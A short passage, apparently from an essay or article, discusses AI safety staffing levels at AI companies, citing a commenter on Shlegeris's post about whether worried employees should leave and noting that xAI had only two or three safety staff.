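The companies with the best conditions for safety staff also tend to have the most of them. A commenter on Shlegeris's post advised worried employees against leaving a company with very few safety staff, but made an exception for Anthropic because many colleagues there would still try to install sensible protections if the employee left. xAI had two or three AI safety staff, so one more would have been a large addition, but Kim's account suggests that the company might have fired that person within three months.
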